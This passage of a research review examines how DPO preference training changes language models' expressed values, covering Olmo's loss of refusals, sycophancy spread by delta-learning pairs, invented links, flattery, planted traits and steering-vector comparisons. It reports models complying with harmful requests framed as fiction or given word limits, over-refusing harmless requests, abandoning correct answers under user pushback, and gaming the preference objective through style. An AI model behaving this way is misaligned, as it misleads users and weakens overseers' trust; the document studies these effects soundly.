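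To see how much this matters, the researchers took the sample answers that most favored each value and calculated the share that were refusals. They compared these refusal scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Values with high refusal scores tended to rank high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A ranking of 265 values may therefore largely reflect how often a model refuses.

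The researchers also built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, with no refusals among the sample answers. Changes in value rankings on this test still correlated with the refusal scores from the original test, though less strongly. Cautious values apparently tend to rise and fall together even when the natural response is to help. This is the study's best evidence of a change beyond refusals, but it is modest. Olmo may have refused some queries that Claude answered, and a general loss of caution could be a single trait measured as many values.

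In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the work, Sun, Conmy and Engels conclude more firmly that most of the value change during DPO comes from Olmo's lower propensity to refuse. They also predicted the changes from the data before training on it. They represented each value as a direction in the SFT model's activations, then measured how far the differences in activations between chosen and rejected answers pointed along each direction. The predicted order of changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual order. They suspect that this method also mostly detects the loss of refusals.

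A refusal counts as a decision under the earlier definition, so Olmo's expressed values did change. But the entries in the ranking probably reflect one broad change rather than many separate ones.

The researchers also trained the SFT model on a smaller version of the preference data, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The swapped labels raised the values with high refusal scores and caused larger changes than the original labels did. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* infers that this SFT model is easier to make safer than less safe. That may be right, but swapping the labels also trained the model to prefer what were usually the worse answers, so some of the larger change may be unrelated to safety.

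### How Ai2 made the preference pairs

The preference pairs come from Dolci, the data collection that Ai2 released with Olmo 3. Dolci has about 260,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. Nearly half follow a recipe called delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected answer. The answers are labeled by model size, without anyone judging which is better.

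The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are weak. The RLHF Book's lecture slides, *From Research to Practice*, contrast it with the recipe for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, in which GPT-4o judged answers from a pool of 22 strong models. The delta learning version needed only two small models, with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and no judge.

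Another 125,000 pairs in Dolci do use a judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers from a pool of 23 open models. According to RLHF Book, Ai2 made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. This keeps the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers wide. The last 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

Ettinger and colleagues showed how much the contrast between paired answers matters. They took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with one from Qwen3-0.6B, raised it to 72.9. They suggest that the large model's answers were no longer good enough to imitate, but that the model could still learn from the difference between the large and small models' answers.

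The gains don't always carry over to other models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), preference pairs from the same two Qwen models improved a small assistant, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, by only 0.17 points on average over seven benchmarks, while a mixed preference dataset made for OLMo 2 improved it by 3.18 points.

Delta learning also risks changing the trained model's values. Qwen3-32B's answers are more accurate than Qwen3-0.6B's, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the labels reward every consistent difference.

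### A trait that no single pair shows

For example, the two models differ in how readily they give in when a user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of the models answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 wordings. Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

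Olmo's sycophantic agreement rose from 12 to 32 percent at the DPO stage. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. The prompts and answers were identical in both runs, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

Yet the pairs don't appear to reward giving way to users. Only 4 percent of the full dataset has more than one turn. The researchers found 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the chosen answer did not abandon a correct claim in any of them. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The larger the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophantic agreement, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be (R² = 0.76, meaning the ratio accounted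 for about three-quarters of the variation).

Bhatia and colleagues looked for a value gap in the answers themselves, but models picked up sycophantic agreement from pairs that contain no visible example of it. Preference training may therefore change a trait even when the measured gap is low.

SFT on the chosen answers had less than half the effect of DPO. Tülu 3, whose original pairs all came from a judged pool, showed slightly less sycophantic agreement after the DPO stage. Its sycophantic agreement more than doubled when the researchers replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models. A varied pool of models probably helps because no single model's habits consistently match the preference labels.

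### Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The loss of refusals is easier to trace. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied the previous generation, OLMo 2 7B, before and after DPO. Both versions usually refused plainly harmful requests. But when such a request included a harmless instruction about form, such as a word limit, the model before DPO still refused, while the model after DPO often complied. For one request to write disinformation, the model after DPO complied in none of 100 attempts without the word limit and in 95 of 100 with it. The effect was even stronger in OLMo 2 32B.

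A word limit doesn't make a request less harmful. The pattern suggests that DPO made the model more responsive to detailed instructions and, as a result, less likely to refuse. It gives little evidence that the model came to favor harm itself, but the priorities reflected in its answers did change.

To find the training pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 generate harmful requests and kept 150 on which the two checkpoints differed. For each request, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT model and subtracted the average activations for the SFT answer from those for the DPO answer. They averaged these 150 differences to get a direction that represents the new behavior. They then computed the same difference for every training pair, chosen minus rejected, and ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely each pair's difference matched that direction.

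In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complies with a crude, sexual or insulting request and the rejected answer declines. Retraining from the SFT checkpoint tested whether these pairs really mattered:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep them but swap chosen and rejected | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

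This is strong causal evidence that the preference pairs changed how the model handles harmful requests. Both removing and swapping pairs also made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often, and swapping lowered its math score a little. The 84 percent figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the most effective of the four ways the researchers tried to pick the source models.

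OLMo 2's data did not follow a consistent policy in the opposite direction either. The bottom of the ranking contained pairs in which the chosen answer refused, and some of those refusals look unreasonable. One declined to write a sarcastic critique of inconsistencies in a children's television show. For each prompt in this dataset, several models from a pool of 20 wrote answers and GPT-4o graded them. The best answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. This procedure can favor a refusal for one borderline request and a compliant answer for the next.

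*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* objects that tracing a behavior to individual preference pairs can leave unexplained why the model learned that behavior instead of its opposite. Every behavior has a most influential pair, so finding one explains less than it seems to. For example, after DPO, Olmo 3 sometimes affirmed a user's apparent delusions. The method found influential pairs that favored compliance and others that favored refusal, but it could not explain why the pairs favoring refusal had failed to prevent the change.

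The method also doesn't work for every trait. Blank and colleagues used it to remove up to 60,000 pairs from Olmo 3's data, but sycophantic agreement barely fell. Sycophantic agreement seems to have come from slight differences spread over the whole dataset, whereas compliance came from recognizable examples.

### Predicting changes before training

In later work, Goodfire tried to predict from the data what DPO would change. For *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. They ran the preference pairs through both and clustered features that tend to be active together. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to a recognizable concept.

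For pair i and feature cluster m, they compute a score u_i,m. Every feature in the cluster counts +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise, and u_i,m is the average. They also sort the pairs into groups with similar subject matter. For a group k, the signal is

Δ_k,m = (average of u_i,m inside group k) − (average of u_i,m outside it)

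The subtraction matters because chosen answers may activate more features just because they are longer. A large positive Δ means the labels favor the concept more on this subject than on others.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO, collected answers to Dolci prompts from both checkpoints, and measured how each cluster had changed. The predictions matched the actual changes with R² = 0.9. A second version of the method groups the pairs by prompt topic to find effects that occur only in certain contexts. Its predictions were weaker (R² = 0.58), partly because a typical group makes up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

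The impressive figure of 0.9 provides little evidence about values by itself, because the concepts that stood out across the whole dataset were mostly formatting, stock refusal phrases and an assistant's tone. Apart from the refusals, these are features of style. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar subjects.

### Fiction, invented links and flattery

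The method did, however, predict that DPO would change refusals. Many of the pairs behind this prediction place a harmful request inside a story or hypothetical. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same research, describes chosen answers that accept the fictional frame and rejected answers that decline. After DPO, the model followed requests of this kind that it had refused before.

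Bhalla and colleagues found that refusals weakened after DPO in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3.1-32B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. DPO therefore seems to have lowered their general tendency to refuse, not just their caution about harm, and part of that change is an improvement for many users.

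The version that groups pairs by prompt turned up narrower effects. Goodfire describes three of them:

- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more web links. On inspection, nearly all of them were made up.
- **Flattery about physics.** Users who offered profound-sounding but meaningless ideas about physics got praise from the trained model. The SFT model had responded neutrally and factually.
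- **Crude fan fiction.** A small group of pairs favored writing a very specific kind of tasteless story over declining to write it. The trained model then wrote such stories enthusiastically.

The links count as a change of style under the earlier test, because an editor could remove them without altering the advice, but a person in distress who relies on an invented address is still worse off. The flattery is closer to a change of value, because the model's answers now favor pleasing the user over correcting a confused idea.

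Ai2's account attributes the fan fiction to Olmo, but Bhalla and colleagues measured the narrow effects in Llama-3.1-8B trained on Olmo's data. This difference matters particularly for sycophancy. Their Llama model already scored high on general sycophancy tests after SFT, and DPO hardly changed its scores, whereas Blank and colleagues saw a large rise in Olmo 3 itself. The tests also differed, since Blank and colleagues measured only whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. "Sycophancy" covers several habits, and DPO on the same pairs can change one while barely affecting another.

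### Retraining on repaired data

If particular concepts in the data cause a change, removing them from the training signal should prevent it. The simplest repair is to delete the pairs or passages that express the concept. Another is to alter the reward:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ × s(x,y)

where s(x,y) measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. With a suitable λ, an answer gains nothing from expressing the concept. With the sign reversed, the correction can strengthen a concept that the data reward only weakly.

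The altered reward gave the best results when applied to refusals. Bhalla and colleagues report that it raised refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across the four models, kept refusals of harmless ones low, and preserved much of DPO's improvement on other benchmarks. The gains in ability therefore did not require weaker refusals. Deleting data could only stop the model from learning to comply, whereas a larger λ could make it safer than it had been after SFT.

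The narrow behaviors were harder to repair. The researchers tested four, the fourth being the model's ability to recognize which benchmark a question came from. The best method for each behavior reduced it, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. After the researchers removed the obvious fan fiction pairs, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger group of similar examples in Olmo's SFT data, so DPO may have strengthened a habit that SFT had already created, using other pairs that happened to favor related behavior.

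Formatting gave the clearest evidence of this kind of connection. DPO on Dolci increased the use of bold text, tables, emojis, dashes and horizontal rules in answers. When the researchers trained against only one of these, the others usually declined too. The features seem to function partly as a single style in the model, so correcting one can affect the others.

### Five planted traits

To check that such repairs can work, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits whose source they knew: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance, and a habit of bringing up goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5 percent of the prompts in Dolci's SFT data. They then replaced the pairs for 5 percent of the DPO prompts with new pairs in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected answer was neutral.

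The models learned the planted traits. The goblin model, for example, mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to ordinary benchmark questions. The altered reward and two other interventions then greatly reduced most of the traits. Deleting individual tokens was less reliable, except for the goblin trait, which a filter can recognize by a few words.

The researchers planted the traits during SFT too because some were absent from the model and, as the first section noted, they consider such behaviors almost impossible to teach later. Under the ideal solution from that section, raising a trait from 5 percent of a model's answers to 50 percent requires a KL divergence of about 0.83 from the reference model. Raising it from one answer in a million to 50 percent requires about 6.2, so a penalty that is easily loose enough for the first change may still prevent the second.

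The claim is probably a little too strong for DPO. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded only for behavior it produces, so a very rare behavior may never be rewarded. DPO supplies the chosen answers, and nothing in its loss prevents them from becoming common. The limit still seems to hold in practice. Menezes and colleagues' Portuguese model, described in the section on refusals, ranked refusals correctly after DPO but never produced one until the researchers used SFT.

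The experiment shows that altering a small share of the data in both SFT and preference training can create a trait that appears on unrelated prompts. Because SFT introduced the traits first, the experiment can't show that preference pairs alone would have created them. Most of the traits are closer to style than to values. Cheerfulness and formality are matters of tone, and only avoidance of conflict plainly affects which position an answer takes.

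### What preference datasets reward

Like Dolci, other preference datasets often reward things their makers didn't intend. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven preference datasets with the same automated method. For each pair of answers, they took the difference between the two text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each dataset to split each difference into a few interpretable features. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

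| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12% |
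| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

Across the datasets, people preferred direct answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences varied, and some conflicted. Annotators for HH-RLHF favored declining unethical requests, while users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, voted heavily against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory signals about whether to refuse.

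Preference data can also misrepresent what annotators value. Sustainability had a low win rate, but Movva and colleagues found that the answers tended to bring it up where it wasn't relevant. The low rate doesn't seem to reflect hostility to the environment, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left. But a model trained on these preferences could learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant, which would change the values it expresses.

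To repair the data, the researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which users had voted against a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer in 8.9 percent of test cases, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. One trained on the relabeled data did so in 46.2 percent, and did no worse on other subjects. Reward models only score answers, so the result doesn't directly show how a chatbot trained on the data would behave.

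Even a correct description of the labels may not predict the effect of training. HH-RLHF favors the safer answer, but when *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applied DPO to Olmo's SFT model with the harmlessness part of that dataset, the model became less safe. The paper's explanation is that the chosen answers, though safer than the rejected ones, were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written. This explanation is incomplete because the DPO loss never compares the chosen answer with the model's own, but the result fits the earlier evidence that training on two unsafe or two safe answers can have unintended effects.

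### Why political stances moved less

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on ordinary data changed most political stances little, whereas the Olmo studies found a marked change in values. These results are compatible, partly because the studies used different data. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF contain few pairs with opposite stances on the tested topics, while Dolci and the OLMo 2 data contain many pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses. Olmo's SFT stage had also included dedicated safety training, so there were more refusals for DPO to remove.

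The measurements differ too. A model could become much readier to write an insulting poem without changing its stance on any of Bhatia and colleagues' 11 topics. The 265-value test can detect such a change, but its ranking can make a small change look large. Suppose the 265 scores were spread evenly between −1 and 1. A value whose score rose by 0.2 would climb about 26 places but win only 55 percent of its contests against a value it used to tie with. The targeted tests avoid this problem, and they show a large change for harmful requests with a word limit.

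A controlled experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a further reason for stability. The researchers trained models on survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They first used SFT to create 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent, then trained each version again on mixtures of the two groups' answers.

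A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every version close to equal agreement with both groups. DPO on a balanced mixture left each version near where it had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. The DPO loss helps explain this. If a share q of the labels on a question favors answer A over answer B, the ideal result is

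new odds of A over B = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

When q is one half, the odds don't change, whereas SFT on the same data pushes the model toward equal shares whatever its starting point. Preference data that don't consistently favor one stance on immigration should therefore tend to preserve the SFT model's stance. Data that favor compliance more often than refusal should shift the model toward compliance.

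DPO changed opinions when the training mixture favored one side, and the change extended, less strongly, to questions outside the training data. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice answers, which are simpler than the advice and essays in the other studies. A more direct comparison would ask Olmo's public SFT and DPO checkpoints the 550 political questions from Bhatia and colleagues. If the stances stayed the same while refusals fell, DPO would have changed one expressed value and preserved others.

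## Can the effect of DPO be reproduced by steering a model's activations?

Researchers can change a model's behavior without retraining it by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations as it generates text. If one such vector had the same effect as DPO, the effect of the training would seem fairly simple. Some researchers have concluded from results of this kind that DPO does not change a model's values. The earliest evidence concerns toxic language.

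### Toxic directions in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a base model from 2019 with 355 million parameters. Each of its 24 layers reads a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text so far, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons, which together add

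Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = g(k_i · x)

Here x is the residual stream, k_i determines which contexts activate neuron i, g is a fixed function, and v_i is what the neuron adds when active. Lee and colleagues call v_i a "value vector", but this section calls it an output vector because it has nothing to do with values in this report's sense.

To find the neurons that promote toxic language, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. They picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Some promoted curse words, and others promoted words such as "idiots" and "hypocritical". Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's activations lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.245.

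DPO lowered the score to 0.208. Its training data paired two continuations of each Wikipedia sentence. The chosen one was GPT-2's own, and the researchers had pushed the rejected one toward toxicity with the same probe.

DPO had barely changed the weights. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same part before DPO, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic output vectors were still in place, but their neurons had become less active. Lee and colleagues traced this to tiny changes in many earlier neurons, which together moved the residual stream away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons. They concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

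They then multiplied k_i by ten for just seven toxic neurons, and the toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to the original GPT-2's 0.453. But they didn't test the original GPT-2 with the same seven neurons amplified, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. If amplification would have raised that model's score far above 0.453, DPO was still having an effect.

Some of DPO's changes here were stylistic. Given the opening "So I'm starting to think she's full of", GPT-2 continued with a curse word and the DPO version with "it", which expresses the same opinion more politely. Other changes also affected the meaning. After "You are such a piece of", GPT-2 produced an insult, while the DPO version wrote "work" and went on to praise the person.

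### Small changes in most of the neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models and found that the toxic neurons account for little of the drop in toxicity. They ran each original model with selected neurons set to their average activations after DPO, a form of activation patching. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons produced 24 percent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 17 percent in Mistral 7B, and about 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

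The rest of the effect came from the whole network. After DPO, 52 to 58 percent of all neurons pushed less toward toxicity, and the others pushed more. These changes largely canceled out, leaving a modest net reduction.

Yang and colleagues then tried to imitate DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons, raising or lowering each one by 1 percent depending on how its output vector lined up with a toxicity probe. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores and the scores from subtracting the probe's direction in the last layer.

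| Model | Original | DPO | Probe direction subtracted | Neurons edited by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.310 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.350 | 0.125 |

Subtracting one direction produced between 50 and 94 percent of DPO's reduction. The small edits matched or exceeded DPO's reduction in every model, but made the models somewhat worse at reproducing ordinary Wikipedia text. The edits worked almost as well when the researchers replaced the probe with a direction made from ten words, five curses and five friendly words such as "hello" and "peace".

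For toxicity, then, steering can do about as much as DPO. But this case was unusually favorable to steering, because the pairs all taught the same contrast and the rejected answers came from pushing GPT-2 along a toxicity direction. It isn't very surprising that pushing the other way has much the same effect as training against those answers.

Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities. That may be right, but a model's values can change without the model losing a capability, just as people who give up swearing still know the words.

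### The claim that DPO teaches behavior and not belief

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that DPO's effect is shallow. In *D-STEER*, they argue that DPO teaches a model to behave as if it believed in aligned values, without making it believe in them.

Their argument starts from the output layer. Let h be the context vector that reaches this layer and e_y the layer's vector for token y. The log-probability of y is then h · e_y − log Z(h), where Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two one-token answers to the same prompt, Z(h) is the same and cancels:

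log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = h · (e_y⁺ − e_y⁻) = h · v

If c is the reference model's value of the same difference, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to h is

−β × σ( −β(h · v − c) ) × v

The coefficient of v is always negative, so the gradient points along −v and training moves h along v. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO steers the model by adding roughly the same vector to its activations whatever the prompt.

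To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two preference datasets, OASST1 and HH-RLHF, keeping the token vectors fixed. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the model's final-layer activations before DPO from those after DPO. They called the average of these differences v*. The individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as v*, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

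They also used singular value decomposition, which breaks a set of vectors down into perpendicular directions and measures the size of each. The second-largest direction was typically less than a tenth the size of the largest. They describe the change as almost "rank-1", meaning that nearly all of it lies along a single direction.

Adding a preference vector, v*, to the original model's activations improved an automated judge's rating of its answers and made them less toxic. At more than moderate strength, the answers began to drift away from the question. Subtracting v* from the DPO-trained model's activations had the opposite effect, and at full strength the model behaved almost as it had before DPO.

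### How much the derivation covers

Real answers have many tokens, and the derivation doesn't extend to them. For a longer answer, the log-probability becomes

log π(y|x) = Σ_t ( h_t · e_y_t − log Z(h_t) )

As soon as the two answers differ, so do their context vectors. The Z terms no longer cancel, and there is no single h for training to move. At a later position in the chosen answer, training pushes h_t along

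e_y_t − Σ_w π(w|h_t) e_w

which is the vector of the actual token minus the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. In the rejected answer the push is reversed. Suppose two 200-token answers differ from the first word on. The identity applies to that first position and to none of the other 398. Razin and colleagues' CHES score, by contrast, covers every position of both answers.

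Even for one-token answers, v depends on the pair. A pair that favors "Paris" over "Lyon" gives a different vector from one that favors "No" over "Yes". Raina and colleagues suggest that the vectors may cluster around a few traits such as helpfulness, which is possible but doesn't follow from the algebra. At one point they also equate v*, the measured average shift, with a difference between two token vectors. They computed the gradient at a grid of points around one context vector and found that it pointed the same way everywhere, but this doesn't show that different pairs share a direction, because the formula guarantees that result whenever v is fixed.

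A more serious problem is that the argument isn't specific to DPO. DPO's push on later tokens in the chosen answer differs from SFT's only in strength. Because the output layer is linear, any training that works through next-token probabilities, including pretraining, moves h along some combination of token vectors. If this were enough to show that a method only steers the model, then pretraining would only steer it too, but nobody thinks a model learns French or chemistry through steering alone.

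*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) had already derived a similar result. It shows that one step of gradient descent on a simplified preference loss is equivalent to steering with a strength equal to the learning rate, but concludes more cautiously that this relates the two methods "to a degree". Like Razin and colleagues' derivation, the proof treats training as if it could adjust activations directly, and it covers only a single step.

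The gradient also shows only where h should move, not what must change in the network to move it there. All the earlier layers contribute to h, and because Raina and colleagues kept the token vectors fixed, the change they measured must have come from those layers. Chen and colleagues instead retrained only the output layer, so their changes were confined to the end of the network.

### What the common shift shows

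The measured shift doesn't depend on the derivation, so it could still be good evidence. But Llama-2-7B is a base model, and Raina and colleagues report no SFT before DPO. Their DPO run therefore had to teach the model to act as an assistant. Because that change applies to nearly every prompt, one would expect roughly this kind of large common shift.

Raina and colleagues report no SFT control. Training the same base model on the chosen answers alone, then measuring the same cosines, would show whether the shift is specific to preference training.

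A cosine of 0.94 also leaves more room for other changes than it seems to. About 12 percent of a shift's squared length lies outside the common direction, and that part is more than a third as long as the common part. A difference between supporting and opposing a ban on cars could easily lie in that part. The singular values don't rule this out, because Raina and colleagues computed them without first subtracting the average shift, and a large average would dominate the first direction almost automatically. Subtracting it would show whether the remaining, prompt-specific changes have any structure.

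The subtraction experiment partly repeats the same finding. If all the shifts are close to their average, then subtracting that average from the trained activations approximately restores the original ones, which the unchanged output layer turns into similar words. This would happen whether training had changed the model's tone or its values. The experiment shows that the final-layer shift affects the output, but not that the shift encodes only style.

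Raina and colleagues measured an automated judge's ratings, toxicity, word overlap with reference answers, truthfulness and helpfulness, none of which is a measure of belief. They didn't test whether the model applies a principle consistently to different cases or defends it in an argument, as Slocum and colleagues did for planted facts. They also didn't test any of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a representation of belief, such as coherence. The model may well not believe in the values it was trained to express, but their results would look the same if it did.

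### Whether one direction can carry a value

A 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, reports that a single direction mediates refusal. Refusal counts here as an expressed value, so if the paper is right, a single direction can control one. The last step in the argument, that a change along one direction must be shallow, would then be wrong.

Other researchers use small updates specifically to change values. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses DPO to train a separate low-rank adapter for each target value, and compares the adapters with steering along a single direction. A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that can change a layer's output along only a few directions. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) urges caution about equating a high-level behavior with one vector, and that caution also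 applies to equating "alignment" with v*.

The effect of a steering vector depends on where in the network it is added. If it is added in the middle, later layers can combine it with the content of the question. The same vector could then lead to "No" when a user asks whether the city should ban cars and "Yes" when the user asks whether cars should be allowed to stay. If it is added at the very end, no later layers can do this. Apart from a rescaling step, adding v* to h changes the score of each token w by v* · e_w, regardless of context. A vector that favors "No" therefore favors it in answer to both questions, which pushes the model to contradict itself.

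Raina and colleagues would have a point if DPO only added a constant to the final activations. Adding a constant could make a model refuse more, since the first words of an answer strongly influence the rest, but it couldn't by itself produce a consistent view about cars. Pairs of oppositely worded questions would be a good test of whether DPO does more than this. If a DPO-trained model answered them consistently and the original model with v* added did not, then adding v* would fail to reproduce an important part of DPO's effect.

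### Steering that depends on the text

If DPO amounted to adding one vector, a model would gain little from a vector that changes with the text. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, made this comparison on two finished assistants, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), freezes the whole model and attaches a sparse autoencoder to one middle layer. A small trainable adapter reads the activations x at each token and decides which features to strengthen or weaken:

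x_steered = x + D(a(x))

Here a(x) is the adapter's list of adjustments, nearly all of which are zero, and D converts them from features back into activations. Despite the method's name, the researchers trained the adapter with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, on preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

On the smaller model, SimPO training of all the weights lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.19. The adapter achieved 92 percent of that reduction, lowering the loss to 2.58. The best fixed vector, the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers, achieved only a third of it, lowering the loss to 5.39.

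This evidence from already-aligned models counts against the single-direction account. It isn't decisive, because the researchers computed their fixed vectors instead of training them, and trained vectors might have done better. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a fixed vector with a preference loss, and *YaPO* (2026) does the same with sparse features. Ferrao and colleagues expect that a trained vector would still fall short on data as varied as UltraFeedback. One of their side results supports this, since a linear probe on the same layer could tell chosen answers from rejected ones only 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. However, the probe had just 800 training examples.

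The strong common shift in Llama-2-7B may have been mostly the change from base model to assistant. The Gemma models were already assistants, so what they still had to learn would have depended more on the prompt. Repeating the D-STEER measurements on an SFT checkpoint would test this.

### A low loss and unreadable answers

The adapter reached a low loss but made the models' answers worse. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's win rate fell from 8.5 to 1.0 percent and the larger one's from 34.7 to 0.2 percent. The larger model's score on grade-school math fell from 76 percent to zero. Some answers lost the spaces between words or switched into other scripts. The Portuguese model that learned to rank refusals but never gave one had also improved on the preference objective without improving its behavior.

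Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a way to see what preference optimization rewards. They used a language model to sort the autoencoder's features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concern topics such as ethics, honesty, flattery and refusal, and "style" features concern punctuation, lists and other formatting. They then switched off the adapter's control over each group and measured the loss again.

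| Features switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Alignment and style | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (the original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the smaller model, the style features accounted for most of the effect, and switching off the alignment features made almost no difference. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking". They calculate that the average style feature mattered about 37 times as much as the average alignment feature in the smaller model, and five to six times as much in the larger one. Under pessimistic assumptions about labeling errors, these ratios fall to about 22 and 3.

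The larger model fits the description less well. With both groups switched off, it kept 55 percent of its improvement, so more than half could come from features in neither group, which probably include features that represent topics such as immigration or free trade. The researchers also trained new adapters that couldn't use style features. In the larger model, the loss was 2.62 instead of 2.46, so style features evidently helped it fit these preferences but were hardly necessary. In the smaller model, the loss rose to 3.90, though its TruthfulQA score improved from 56 to 60 percent.

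Because the answers were so poor, it is also unclear how much we can learn from the adapter about ordinary preference training. SimPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values for that reason. The publicly released 9B model with full SimPO training still solved 78 percent of the math problems, so full training can't have had quite the same effect.

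### Steering without training

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, used sparse features more gently and got readable answers. They started from versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B that they describe as having had SFT on HH-RLHF, and used UltraFeedback for the preference pairs. Their method, Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment (DSPA), counts features and involves no gradient training of the steering policy. For each prompt feature i and answer feature j, it computes

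A_ij = average over pairs of G_i(x) × ( ρ_j(y⁺) − ρ_j(y⁻) )

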